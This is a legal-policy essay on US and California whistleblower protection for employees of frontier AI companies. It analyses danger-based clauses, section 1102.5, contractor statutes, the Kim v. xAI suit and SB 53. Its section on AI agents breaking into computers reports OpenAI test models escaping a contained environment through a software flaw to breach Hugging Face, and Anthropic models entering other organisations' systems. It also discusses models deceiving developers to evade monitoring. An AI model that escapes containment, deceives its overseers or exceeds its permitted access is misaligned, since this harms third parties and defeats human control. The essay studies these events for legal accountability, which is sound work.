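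The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, at first found none of Chambers's statements protected because it saw a "classic policy disagreement" about which reasonable people could differ. In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit sent the case back because the board had taken this test from claims about gross mismanagement. A warning about danger can be protected even if it also criticises a policy.

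When the case returned, the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010) applied three factors:

1. how likely the danger is to cause harm;
2. when the harm may occur;
3. how bad the consequences could be.

The first two affect whether a danger is specific, and the third affects whether it is substantial.

Chambers had said that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the law protected this statement. Accidents are a serious danger, she had identified a cause, and the harm had already happened. Her experience in public safety helped show that her belief was reasonable. Since having four officers was only recommended, she might have struggled to show that anyone had broken a law.

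The court did not protect her statement that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year. Money affects how well the police can protect people, but she had not connected that figure to any particular danger.

The court sent the case back again for the board to decide whether the department would have dismissed her anyway. In January 2011, more than seven years after the interview, the board ordered the department to reinstate her.

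### When the harm may never happen

In an earlier case, *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), a psychologist at a federal prison camp had complained about its arrangements for inmates at risk of suicide. The Federal Circuit ruled against the psychologist because it considered the warning too speculative, holding that a danger that might only arise in the future did not qualify.

A warning about future harm can still be protected. In *Braga v. Department of the Army* (1992), which the Federal Circuit cited in Chambers's case, the merit board protected a complaint by a designer of body armour. He had warned that soldiers faced mines far more powerful than those the army had told him to design for. The harm depended on a soldier encountering such a mine, but the designer could compare the actual threat with the specification.

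Braga, like Curtis Ewbank in his complaint about the 737 MAX, argued that a design could be dangerous even if it met the requirements. Under the aviation statute, Ewbank would have had to look for a violation, whereas the danger clause allowed Braga to say that the requirement itself was too weak.

The distinction between *Herman* and *Braga* is not very clear, since suicide is a known danger in prisons too. The best explanation may be that Braga could describe in more detail how the harm would occur.

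Reports of low-probability disasters are especially hard to protect. Suppose one employee reports a road where accidents will almost certainly kill two people next year, and another reports an AI model that has a 1 percent chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people. The AI model would cause 100 deaths on average, 50 times as many as the road, but the employee who reports the road has the easier claim under *Chambers*.

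A court could weigh the three factors together, in which case the size of a possible disaster can make up for its low probability. But the 2008 opinion also said that a disclosure should not be protected if harm could result only under "speculative or improbable conditions". If a court treats this as a separate minimum for probability, the second employee loses no matter how many people could die.

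The word "likely" causes a similar problem in the British clause. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about likely breaches of law, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. An employee worried about a 1 percent chance of disaster could still argue that the clause requires only that people are likely to be *endangered*, not that they are likely to be hurt. Someone who crosses a motorway on foot is in danger even if they will probably reach the other side.

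An employee who has found that a model gives expert help with a pathogen can describe the ability and show the test results, but the employer could answer that nobody is likely to misuse the model or that its safeguards would prevent misuse. An employee who fears that some future model will escape human control has no comparable test results and cannot say when the harm would occur. This employee would probably lose under the *Chambers* factors, even if many experts shared the fear.

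The timing factor also gives employees an incentive to wait for the first victims, which strengthens their claim but makes their warning less useful.

### Disagreement and fair warning

The decisions above give only limited support to critics' worry that danger-based protection turns ordinary disagreements into legal claims. The court in *Chambers* separated the accident report from the budget request, and Herman lost. In 2012, Congress also excluded lawful policy decisions from the civil-service statute unless the employee reasonably believes that they involve a danger or another listed kind of wrongdoing.

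*Fincham* gives the critics more support, because a remark about stress is very different from a warning about public safety. A looser clause also helps some people whose complaints deserve to be heard. James Carter, the basketball coach, would probably struggle to show that protein drinks posed a substantial and specific danger to the public. Under the British clause, he would need only a reasonable belief that the advice had endangered one student and that reporting it was in the public interest.

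The critics also complain that employers cannot know in advance which reports count. Chambers's case suggests that they are right, and employees face the same uncertainty. An administrative judge and one of the two board members found none of her statements protected. The other member found several protected, and the Federal Circuit needed only one protected statement to reject the charge about her security remarks.

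But uncertainty matters less here than it did in Justice Baxter's dissent in *Green* or in the debate about a general duty of care. A danger clause only forbids an employer to punish the person who reports a danger; it does not require the employer to remove the danger. An employer that cannot tell whether a report qualifies can stay within the law by not punishing the employee. One drawback is that managers may hesitate to dismiss an employee who performs poorly but has recently reported a danger.

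Defenders say these laws cover hazards that legislators have not addressed. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) apply this argument to the people who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter. *Chambers* and *Braga* confirm that employees can show a danger without relying on a violation. But those cases involved traffic accidents and landmines, which are familiar hazards, and both employees could point to facts that outsiders understood. The cases provide less evidence about how judges would treat a new technology whose dangers experts dispute.

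A law could also cover lawful hazards by protecting employees who report that a company has broken its own policies. A draft report by a California working group on AI seemed to suggest protecting reports of lawful risks only in such cases. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Protecting reports of danger does not have this effect, because the danger is the same whatever the company has promised.

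### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect AI workers across the United States who report a danger even if no law has been broken. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, places the bill in a line of laws for particular sectors, including nuclear energy and airlines. Unlike AI, those two industries already had extensive safety rules when Congress protected their whistleblowers.

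The bill would cover three kinds of report:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security failure that could allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire AI technology that is at or beyond the state of the art.

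An employee would need only a reasonable belief in one of these. The security clause is the easiest to satisfy, because the employee would not have to show that a theft was likely or that it would hurt anyone.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, including those who don't work for AI developers, so it could protect a nurse who reports a dangerous diagnostic system at a hospital. These workers could report to a manager, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress, but the bill would not protect them if they went to a newspaper, as Chambers did.

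A worker who wins would get their job back, double back pay and compensation. No contract could waive these rights. The Labor Department would handle complaints under the procedures and burden of proof in AIR21, the aviation statute, but AI workers could also go to court if the department hadn't decided their case within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, but the worker must first complain to the department, apparently within AIR21's 90 days.

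The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is the weakest part of the danger clause. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to delete the phrase. They argue that whistleblowers would have to show both that there was a danger and that the response was inadequate, while an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. The reasonable-belief test would ease that burden, since an employee could be wrong about the response and still be protected.

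The phrase could cause more trouble for an employee who acts quickly. Suppose an engineer tells a manager about alarming test results on the day they arrive. The company has not yet had time to respond, so the engineer may not be reporting a failure. The company could fire the engineer and argue that the bill protects only a later complaint about inaction. A court might reject that perverse reading, but Congress could prevent the argument by protecting reports of the danger itself.

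Gitau and colleagues also found gaps in who and what the bill covers. Researchers at an outside testing organisation may have no protection against the AI company whose model they test, because that company does not employ them. Breaches of state AI laws would not count as violations, although an employee could still report any serious danger that resulted.

The table applies the two tests to the five concerns from the previous section. The middle column uses the ordinary danger test, as in New York's law, regardless of whether the company also broke a rule.

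| Concern | Substantial and specific danger | Federal AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a promised biological-risk test before release | Only if other evidence suggests the model is dangerous | Same, unless the company also broke federal law |
| An unreleased model gives expert-level help with a pathogen | Probably, if the company plans to release it without good safeguards | Probably, if the company has had time to respond and done too little |
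| AI agents under test entered another organisation's computers | Depends on what harm was likely | Possibly, as an unaddressed danger or a breach of computer-crime law |
| Model weights are poorly secured, but nobody has stolen them | Only if theft is likely and would endanger the public | Yes, if the model is at or beyond the state of the art |
| A chatbot harms many vulnerable users one at a time | Probably, if evidence links it to the harm | Probably, if the company has done too little |

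The chatbot fits the danger test fairly well because people have already been harmed. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, argues that the bill would cover a report that a model contributes to users' psychotic episodes, while SB 53's catastrophic-risk clause probably would not. But a danger clause does not cover every serious harm. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by whistleblower lawyers, mentions biased hiring software among the risks employees might expose. Unfair hiring is not usually a danger to health or safety, so an employee would have to report it as a violation of discrimination law.

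Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the bill in May 2025, led by Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee. A matching House bill also has sponsors from both parties. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial opposition from industry.

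But the bill has not become law. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

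### What replaces the rulebook

Under a law that protects reports of danger, coverage depends on how large the danger is and how well the employee can support the claim, not on whether a rule exists. Such a law can therefore protect as many reports in an industry with few safety rules as in one with many, although a strict threshold would exclude most reports in both.

A danger clause cannot fully replace detailed rules. If the inspector who found the undersized weld at the nuclear plant had only a danger clause, the drawing and his measurement would no longer be enough. He would have to argue that one weld, 2 millimetres too thin, was a substantial and specific danger to the public. The plant could reply that the weld would probably hold and that the reactor had a backup cooling system.

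Many disasters develop from small failures like this, each of which looks minor on its own. Detailed rules let employees report these failures without having to predict an accident. A danger clause helps most when one employee already has strong evidence of a serious threat. Employees are more likely to have such evidence if a rule requires the company to test for the danger and record the results.

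## Which existing laws can employees of frontier AI companies rely on?

Employees of frontier AI companies can use several older laws, but most protect only reports of a violation or a fraud. The main exceptions are two federal statutes for employees of government contractors, which also cover reports of serious danger. New York and Illinois also protect people who work there when they report a danger, and California's SB 53 does the same for a limited group of employees.

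The same five concerns as before, now labelled A to E, help to compare these laws:

- **Concern A:** a skipped biological-risk test that the company had promised
- **Concern B:** an unreleased model that gives expert-level help with a pathogen, with no promise broken
- **Concern C:** AI agents under test that entered another organisation's computers
- **Concern D:** poorly secured model weights that nobody has stolen
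- **Concern E:** a chatbot that harms many vulnerable users one at a time

### Section 1102.5 and secrecy

The Institute for Law & AI considers section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important whistleblower law for employees of frontier AI companies. It covers violations of law on any subject, so they can report violations of almost any other statute. The current version also protects employees whose job is to make such reports, which helps people who test models for dangerous behaviour. Under the aviation statute, by contrast, an employee who reports problems only as part of the job may have no protection.

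Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee, objected in 2024 to the company's use of copyrighted material to build ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government. An employee who raised the same concern with a manager could cite federal copyright law, even if a court later ruled the use legal. But someone who found that an unreleased model could help a person spread a disease might have no law to cite.

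Trade-secret law adds to this employee's problem. Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but the Institute for Law & AI explains that the disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Test results for an unreleased model could easily be a trade secret, so an employee who sends them to the government under concern B risks a lawsuit as well as dismissal.

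Confidentiality agreements can also deter employees from reporting. Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports, but the Institute doubts that this wording covers an agreement that one employee signs individually. In 2024, OpenAI was found to have made departing employees choose between signing a broad agreement of this kind and losing their vested equity, which for one of them was worth about $1.7 million, according to Gantt. A court might have refused to enforce the agreement against a whistleblower, but few people would risk that much money on that chance. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms.

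### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. It has no whistleblower protection of its own, but an employee in California who reports a violation to a manager or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can rely on section 1102.5.

Concern A could involve deception. A company that tells customers it tests every model for biological risks may be misleading them if managers skip the test. However, a statement is deceptive only if it is likely to affect customers' decisions. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care about the test, but a hospital or university choosing a supplier might.

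A broken promise is also not always a lie, since the company may have intended to run the test when it published its framework. The employee's case would be stronger if the company kept advertising the test after managers knew that nobody had run it. A company can avoid this problem by promising less, just as the operator of the pressure vessel could weaken its own inspection plan.

The ban on unfair practices applies regardless of what the company said. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. An employee could argue that a chatbot meets this test if it deepens users' delusions, because people in a mental health crisis may be unable to protect themselves. The company could answer that most users benefit, or that the chatbot did not cause the harm.

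Consumer law offers little help with concern B, because the company has neither sold the model nor said anything false about it.

### Misleading investors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, certain other frauds or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. They can report to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are publicly traded. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, planned to list its shares in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on private investors, and the Act would generally cover their employees only after the companies registered shares with the SEC.

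The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 can help employees of private companies too, because the ban on securities fraud also applies to private share sales. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only a manager isn't covered. OpenAI whistleblowers did go to the SEC in 2024, but their complaint was about secrecy rather than a dangerous model. Their lawyers argued that the company's confidentiality agreements broke the agency's rules.

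An employee with a safety concern would have to connect it to something the company told investors. If executives tell investors that every new model has passed a biological-risk test, an employee who knows that one model skipped it may be reporting fraud. But the false statement must matter to investors, and the executives must have known it was false or at least been reckless. If executives tell investors nothing about such tests, they usually haven't deceived them.

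Unlike section 1102.5, Sarbanes-Oxley bars employers from using an agreement signed beforehand to force a claim into private arbitration. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let eight former SpaceX engineers keep their retaliation lawsuit in open court even though they had signed arbitration agreements. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*, the court relied on a 2022 law that makes an exception for sexual harassment cases. Someone fired for raising an AI safety concern could not use that exception.

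### When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers

Concern C has already come true. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced a breach of its internal systems and said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). OpenAI later confirmed that the system was made up of its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability.

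*AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), explains that OpenAI had relaxed its models' safeguards and put the models in an isolated environment with one controlled link to the outside. The models found a flaw in the software controlling the link, reached the open internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. They took about 17,000 actions in less than two days.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left some test environments connected to the internet.

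A person who knowingly did this would commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (Alston & Bird, 2026). But the main offences require someone to enter a computer intentionally and without permission, and neither company seems to have wanted its models to enter these systems. In August 2026, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no court had decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

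They suggest that prosecutors could use a provision on recklessness. A company might be reckless if it switches off a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it connected to the internet in any way. But the provision covers reckless damage only if the access itself was intentional, so the argument does not fully solve the problem.

In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asked how OpenAI's case differed, since Morris's program was also an experiment that got out. One difference is that Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged only the damage, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its models.

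*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) has the same limitation as a precedent, because Porsche meant to send the software update at issue. The court allowed a computer-crime claim over the remote update, which had caused unintended damage to a car. A prosecutor in an AI case might argue that a company that tells its models to attack computers intends whatever access follows. A court could reasonably reject this argument if the company had named a specific target inside the test.

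In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise computer-crime cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally. His order may make prosecution more likely, but it cannot change what the statute requires.

A whistleblower does not have to wait for a court to settle these questions, because section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. To show this, an employee could point out that experienced lawyers take the possibility seriously. The employee's case would be stronger if managers knew that models had escaped from an earlier test and ran the next one without fixing the problem. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments and who approved each reduction in safeguards. These records could help a careful company defend itself or help an employee show that managers had ignored a warning.

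If AI agents have entered a company's systems, the company may find it easier to sue for negligence. According to legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, it would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. However, Section 1102.5 may not protect an employee who reports negligence. Although California's Civil Code contains a general duty of ordinary care, a court may hesitate to treat every careless act as a violation of a statute.

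An employee who thinks a test is unsafe has even less to report before any intrusion happens. For this reason, the British law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the UK's 1990 computer-crime law, and asks whether it should be an offence to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. If California had such an offence, employees could use section 1102.5 to report a badly contained test in time to stop it.

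### Export controls and workplace safety

Export-control rules restrict sending certain technology abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals in the United States. If the rules cover a model's weights, an employee could report a company for sharing them without a licence. But concern D is about a theft that has not happened, and poor security alone is not an export.

Workplace-safety law does not help with the five concerns, because the people in danger are mostly outside the company. A California whistleblower notice published by CSUDH, a state university, likewise includes unsafe working conditions only where they threaten employees' safety or health. Workplace-safety law could still help an electrician at a data centre or someone who reviews violent chatbot conversations all day.

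### Employees of federal contractors

Two federal statutes protect some private employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". One, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, applies to contractors of most federal agencies. The other, 10 U.S.C. § 4701, applies to contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. Both also cover subcontractors and grant recipients. Their wording matches the civil-service statute, so a court would probably apply the *Chambers* factors.

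In July 2025, the Defense Department announced awards worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's was an "other transaction agreement", which falls outside the usual procurement rules. Section 4701 defines a contractor as someone with a contract from an agency, so a company could argue that such an agreement does not count. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, has contracts with NASA, but an xAI employee would have to show that working for a contractor's subsidiary is enough. Employees would also have to check that their company's award was still in force.

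The wording of both statutes suggests that the danger need not relate to the contract. In the U.S. Code, section 4712 covers mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law only if they relate to a federal contract or grant, but it attaches no such condition to danger. Section 4701 is clearer still, because it lists contract-related misconduct in two items and danger in a separate third.

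On this reading, a safety tester who never works on the government project could report concern B. The employer could reply that Congress wrote these statutes to protect federal money and programmes, and that retaliation complaints go to the inspector general of the agency involved, who may know little about a consumer chatbot. These are fair points about the statutes' purpose, but to rule for the employer, a court would have to add a condition that Congress left out.

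The procedure is better than under many of the laws described earlier:

- Employees can report to Congress, an inspector general, law enforcement, an official who oversees the contract, or a manager or colleague responsible for dealing with misconduct. The statutes do not cover reports to journalists.
- They have three years to complain of retaliation, compared with 90 days under the aviation statute.
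- If the agency refuses to help or has not decided within 210 days, they can generally sue in federal court and ask for a jury.
- No agreement or company policy can waive these rights.

Neither statute protects a report about an intelligence agency's activities or about something the employee discovered while providing services to one. This could exclude reports about some of the most sensitive uses of AI.

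### The five concerns under existing law

The table leaves out SB 53 and assumes that the employee reports to the right person. The last column also assumes that the employer is a federal contractor and that the danger need not relate to the contract.

| Concern | Section 1102.5 | Securities laws | Contractor statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The company skipped a promised biological-risk test | Arguable: the promise may have misled customers | Arguable: only if the company misled investors about something important | Arguable: the employee needs other evidence that the model is dangerous |
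| B. An unreleased model gives expert-level help with a pathogen | Not covered: the company has probably broken no law | Not covered: the company has misled nobody | Arguable: the test results are strong evidence, but the company could point to its safeguards |
| C. AI agents entered another organisation's computers | Arguable: it may be a crime even though nobody intended it | Arguable: only if the company misled investors about it | Arguable: depends on what harm was likely |
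| D. The company secures its weights poorly | Arguable if the company exaggerated its security to customers, otherwise not covered | Arguable if the company exaggerated its security to investors, otherwise not covered | Arguable: only if theft is likely and would endanger the public |
| E. A chatbot harms many vulnerable users | Arguable: it may be an unfair or deceptive practice | Arguable: only if the company misled investors about the harm | Arguable: people have already been hurt, but the company may dispute the cause |

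None of these laws clearly covers any of the five concerns. Protection for concern B depends entirely on the contractor statutes. If two engineers at different companies found the same dangerous ability, those statutes might protect only the one whose company sells software to the government.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

A lawsuit filed in June 2026 shows how an AI employee's lawyers use these laws. Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and later led a team there. In *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, Kim says that from late 2024 he repeatedly told colleagues and managers that the company was neglecting the safety of its chatbot, Grok. He says he warned that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and that he proposed stronger tests and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions.

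Kim also studied Grok's treatment of different racial groups. He says he sent a report on discrimination to xAI's legal department in August 2025 and updated Elon Musk on the project on September 12. His supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, dismissed him three days later, shortly before Kim was due to present the work to the company's leaders. These are only allegations, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal.

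Kim is suing under section 1102.5 and a related section of the Labor Code, and has also brought a public-policy claim. To connect his concerns to violations, his lawyers cite several laws:

- **Weapons law.** A federal statute forbids giving someone instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use them for a violent federal crime. Kim says that xAI knew or had reason to know about some users' intentions. Having reason to know is less than the statute requires, and a chatbot company rarely knows what a particular user is planning.
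- **AI policy.** A section of California's Government Code declares that AI systems should not discriminate and that generative AI needs safeguards against risks such as bioterrorism. This is close to what Kim complained about, but the wording sounds more like a statement of principle than a duty that a company can breach. It may therefore be more useful for his public-policy claim.
- **Consumer law.** Kim believed that xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe, unbiased and accurate.

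Kim also alleges that Ba misdescribed a model to avoid testing required by EU rules, and that Musk had to intervene. Section 1102.5 covers only American law, so a breach of EU law alone would not help an employee relying on it.

Kim's lawyers did not use the contractor statutes, although xAI had received its Defense Department award two months before he lost his job. If section 4701 covers that award, he would have until September 2028 to complain to the department's inspector general. But the inspector general does not have to investigate a complaint that another proceeding has already addressed, so a ruling in his current lawsuit could leave him without that option.

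### Is existing law enough?

The Institute for Law & AI thinks the most important gap in section 1102.5 is that it doesn't protect employees who report dangers that break no law. Schneier's question about OpenAI suggests a different view, that prosecutors and courts could apply old, broad laws to new technology. Kim's lawsuit gives this view some support, since his lawyers found a statute for nearly every concern he had raised. According to Gantt, an employee fired for disclosing a serious risk might also win a public-policy claim.

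Existing law probably covers more than the Institute's argument suggests once a company has misled someone, its chatbot has hurt users or its agents have entered another company's systems. It gives much less protection to an employee who discovers a danger early, as in concern B, when a warning would be most useful.

Even where an old law might apply, employees may not know about it when they have to decide whether to speak. Kim's lawyers filed their list of statutes almost nine months after he lost his job.

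## How far does California's SB 53 close the gap?

SB 53 most helps employees who can show that a developer broke its own published safety promises, because breaking them is now illegal. It is less help to an employee who finds a danger but no broken promise. Only employees with certain safety responsibilities can report such a danger under SB 53, and only if it could lead to a catastrophe.

### New rules to break

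The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The main duties are:

- **Safety framework (large developers only).** The company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including tests for dangerous abilities, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally.
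- **Transparency reports.** Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model by the time it releases the model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results.
- **Internal use (large developers only).** The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, normally every three months.
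- **Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must tell the same office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
- **Honest statements.** No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. Large developers may not make one about whether they follow their framework either. Statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt.

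Under section 1102.5, any employee can report a breach of these duties. The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees can now correct a company's false claims about its safety framework, though only by telling the authorities or people inside the company.

Only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per breach, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect. An employee of a smaller frontier developer is still protected when reporting a missing transparency report or an unreported incident, because section 1102.5 covers suspected violations whether or not they carry a penalty. South Korea's whistleblower law, by contrast, does not protect reports of breaches that carry no penalty or sanction.

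### Which companies meet the thresholds?

In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI named OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. xAI almost certainly counts as large now too, because SpaceX owns it and the revenue test includes affiliates.

Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic also earn far more than $500 million a year. Whether the law covers them as large firms therefore depends on how much computing they used to train their models, which companies rarely publish. That total includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run. In December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press described Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law.

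### A company's promises as a source of violations

The duty to follow a published framework is a management-based rule, like the duty of nuclear plants to follow their own procedures. How much an employee can report therefore depends on what the company has promised. The following two commitments are invented:

- **Company X:** "Before every release, outside biologists will test the model with 100 questions about pathogens. If it answers more than 20 correctly, we will not release it until our safeguards pass a second test."
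- **Company Y:** "We assess biological risks as appropriate and apply proportionate safeguards."

| What the employee finds | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the model before release | Violation | Arguable |
| Company staff ran the test instead of outsiders | Violation | No violation |
| The model answered 35 questions correctly, and the company released it without a second test | Violation | Arguable |
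| The model gives dangerous help with a pathogen that the questions do not cover | No violation | Arguable |

As with the pressure vessel, the vague promise may cover a hazard that the precise one misses, but Company Y's employee has to persuade a court about what was appropriate.

SB 53 does little to stop a company from writing a framework like Company Y's. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill does not set particular standards for what companies disclose. Nuclear plants, by contrast, must have criteria for judging whether important work is satisfactory. An AI employee could still report a framework that omits one of the ten required subjects. In *Nosal-Tabor*, the court similarly found items missing from a hospital's procedures.

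A dispute over OpenAI's framework shows how ambiguity can help a company. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. Its framework requires extra safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently not put these safeguards in place.

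OpenAI answered that they were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

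Section 1102.5 would probably have protected an OpenAI employee who reported this, even if OpenAI's reading is correct. The employee would have needed only reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken its framework, and a lawyer who knew the law well thought it had. But OpenAI set out its narrower reading in the safety report for the model, which could make a similar complaint harder to support in the future.

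Companies can also withdraw promises, and an employee cannot report a company for breaking a promise it has already withdrawn. A company must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This seems to let it act on a new version weeks before publishing it, so an employee who checks the website in the meantime could be relying on a promise that the company has already dropped. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines.

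### Danger without a breach

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 created, also protects some employees when the developer has broken no rule. As reproduced by FindLaw, it covers reports of "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. A catastrophic risk must meet all of these conditions:

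1. It is foreseeable and material.
2. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model would materially contribute to the harm.
3. The harm would be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count.
4. The harm would come from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

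The last two conditions exclude some very large harms. If a criminal directed an AI agent to shut down a power grid, causing $5 billion in damage, the risk probably would not qualify, because a human was in charge. It could qualify if the agent acted alone. The definition would also exclude 200 deaths that a model contributed to in 200 separate conversations.

SB 53 makes three further exceptions. One is for information that people can find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. An employer might therefore answer a report about a pathogen by pointing to a textbook, and the employee would have to explain what the model adds. Another is for harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

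The third exception, for lawful activity of the federal government, is the most controversial. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, objected in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that lawful government activity can still be very dangerous, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada. Some employees could seek protection under the federal contractor statutes instead, but those don't cover reports about intelligence agencies' activities.

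The definition sets no minimum probability. But the wording of section 1107.1 closely follows the civil-service statute, so a court might apply the *Chambers* factors. Under those factors, it is unclear whether a small chance of a very large disaster qualifies.

### Who counts as a covered employee?

The danger clause protects only covered employees, whom SB 53 defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A critical safety incident is any of the following:

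- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this causes death, bodily injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not include tests designed to elicit such deception.

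The first item in SB 53's incident-reporting requirements does not mention property damage, so a company does not have to report a theft of model weights that causes only financial loss. However, an employee who works to prevent such thefts may still be a covered employee.

The Institute for Law & AI thinks SB 53's definition of a covered employee could include everyone who works on information security, and perhaps a large share of a company's staff. A narrower reading would include only the safety team, or only those members of it who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute expects that a court may have to decide. Until then, an engineer who finds a danger while doing other work can't be sure whether the law covers them.

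### Reporting, suing and confidentiality

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The Office of Emergency Services is not among them, although companies must send their incident reports there. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law to that office may therefore lose protection. An employee could also lose protection by telling a company lawyer who is neither their manager nor a covered employee. Luskin adds that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

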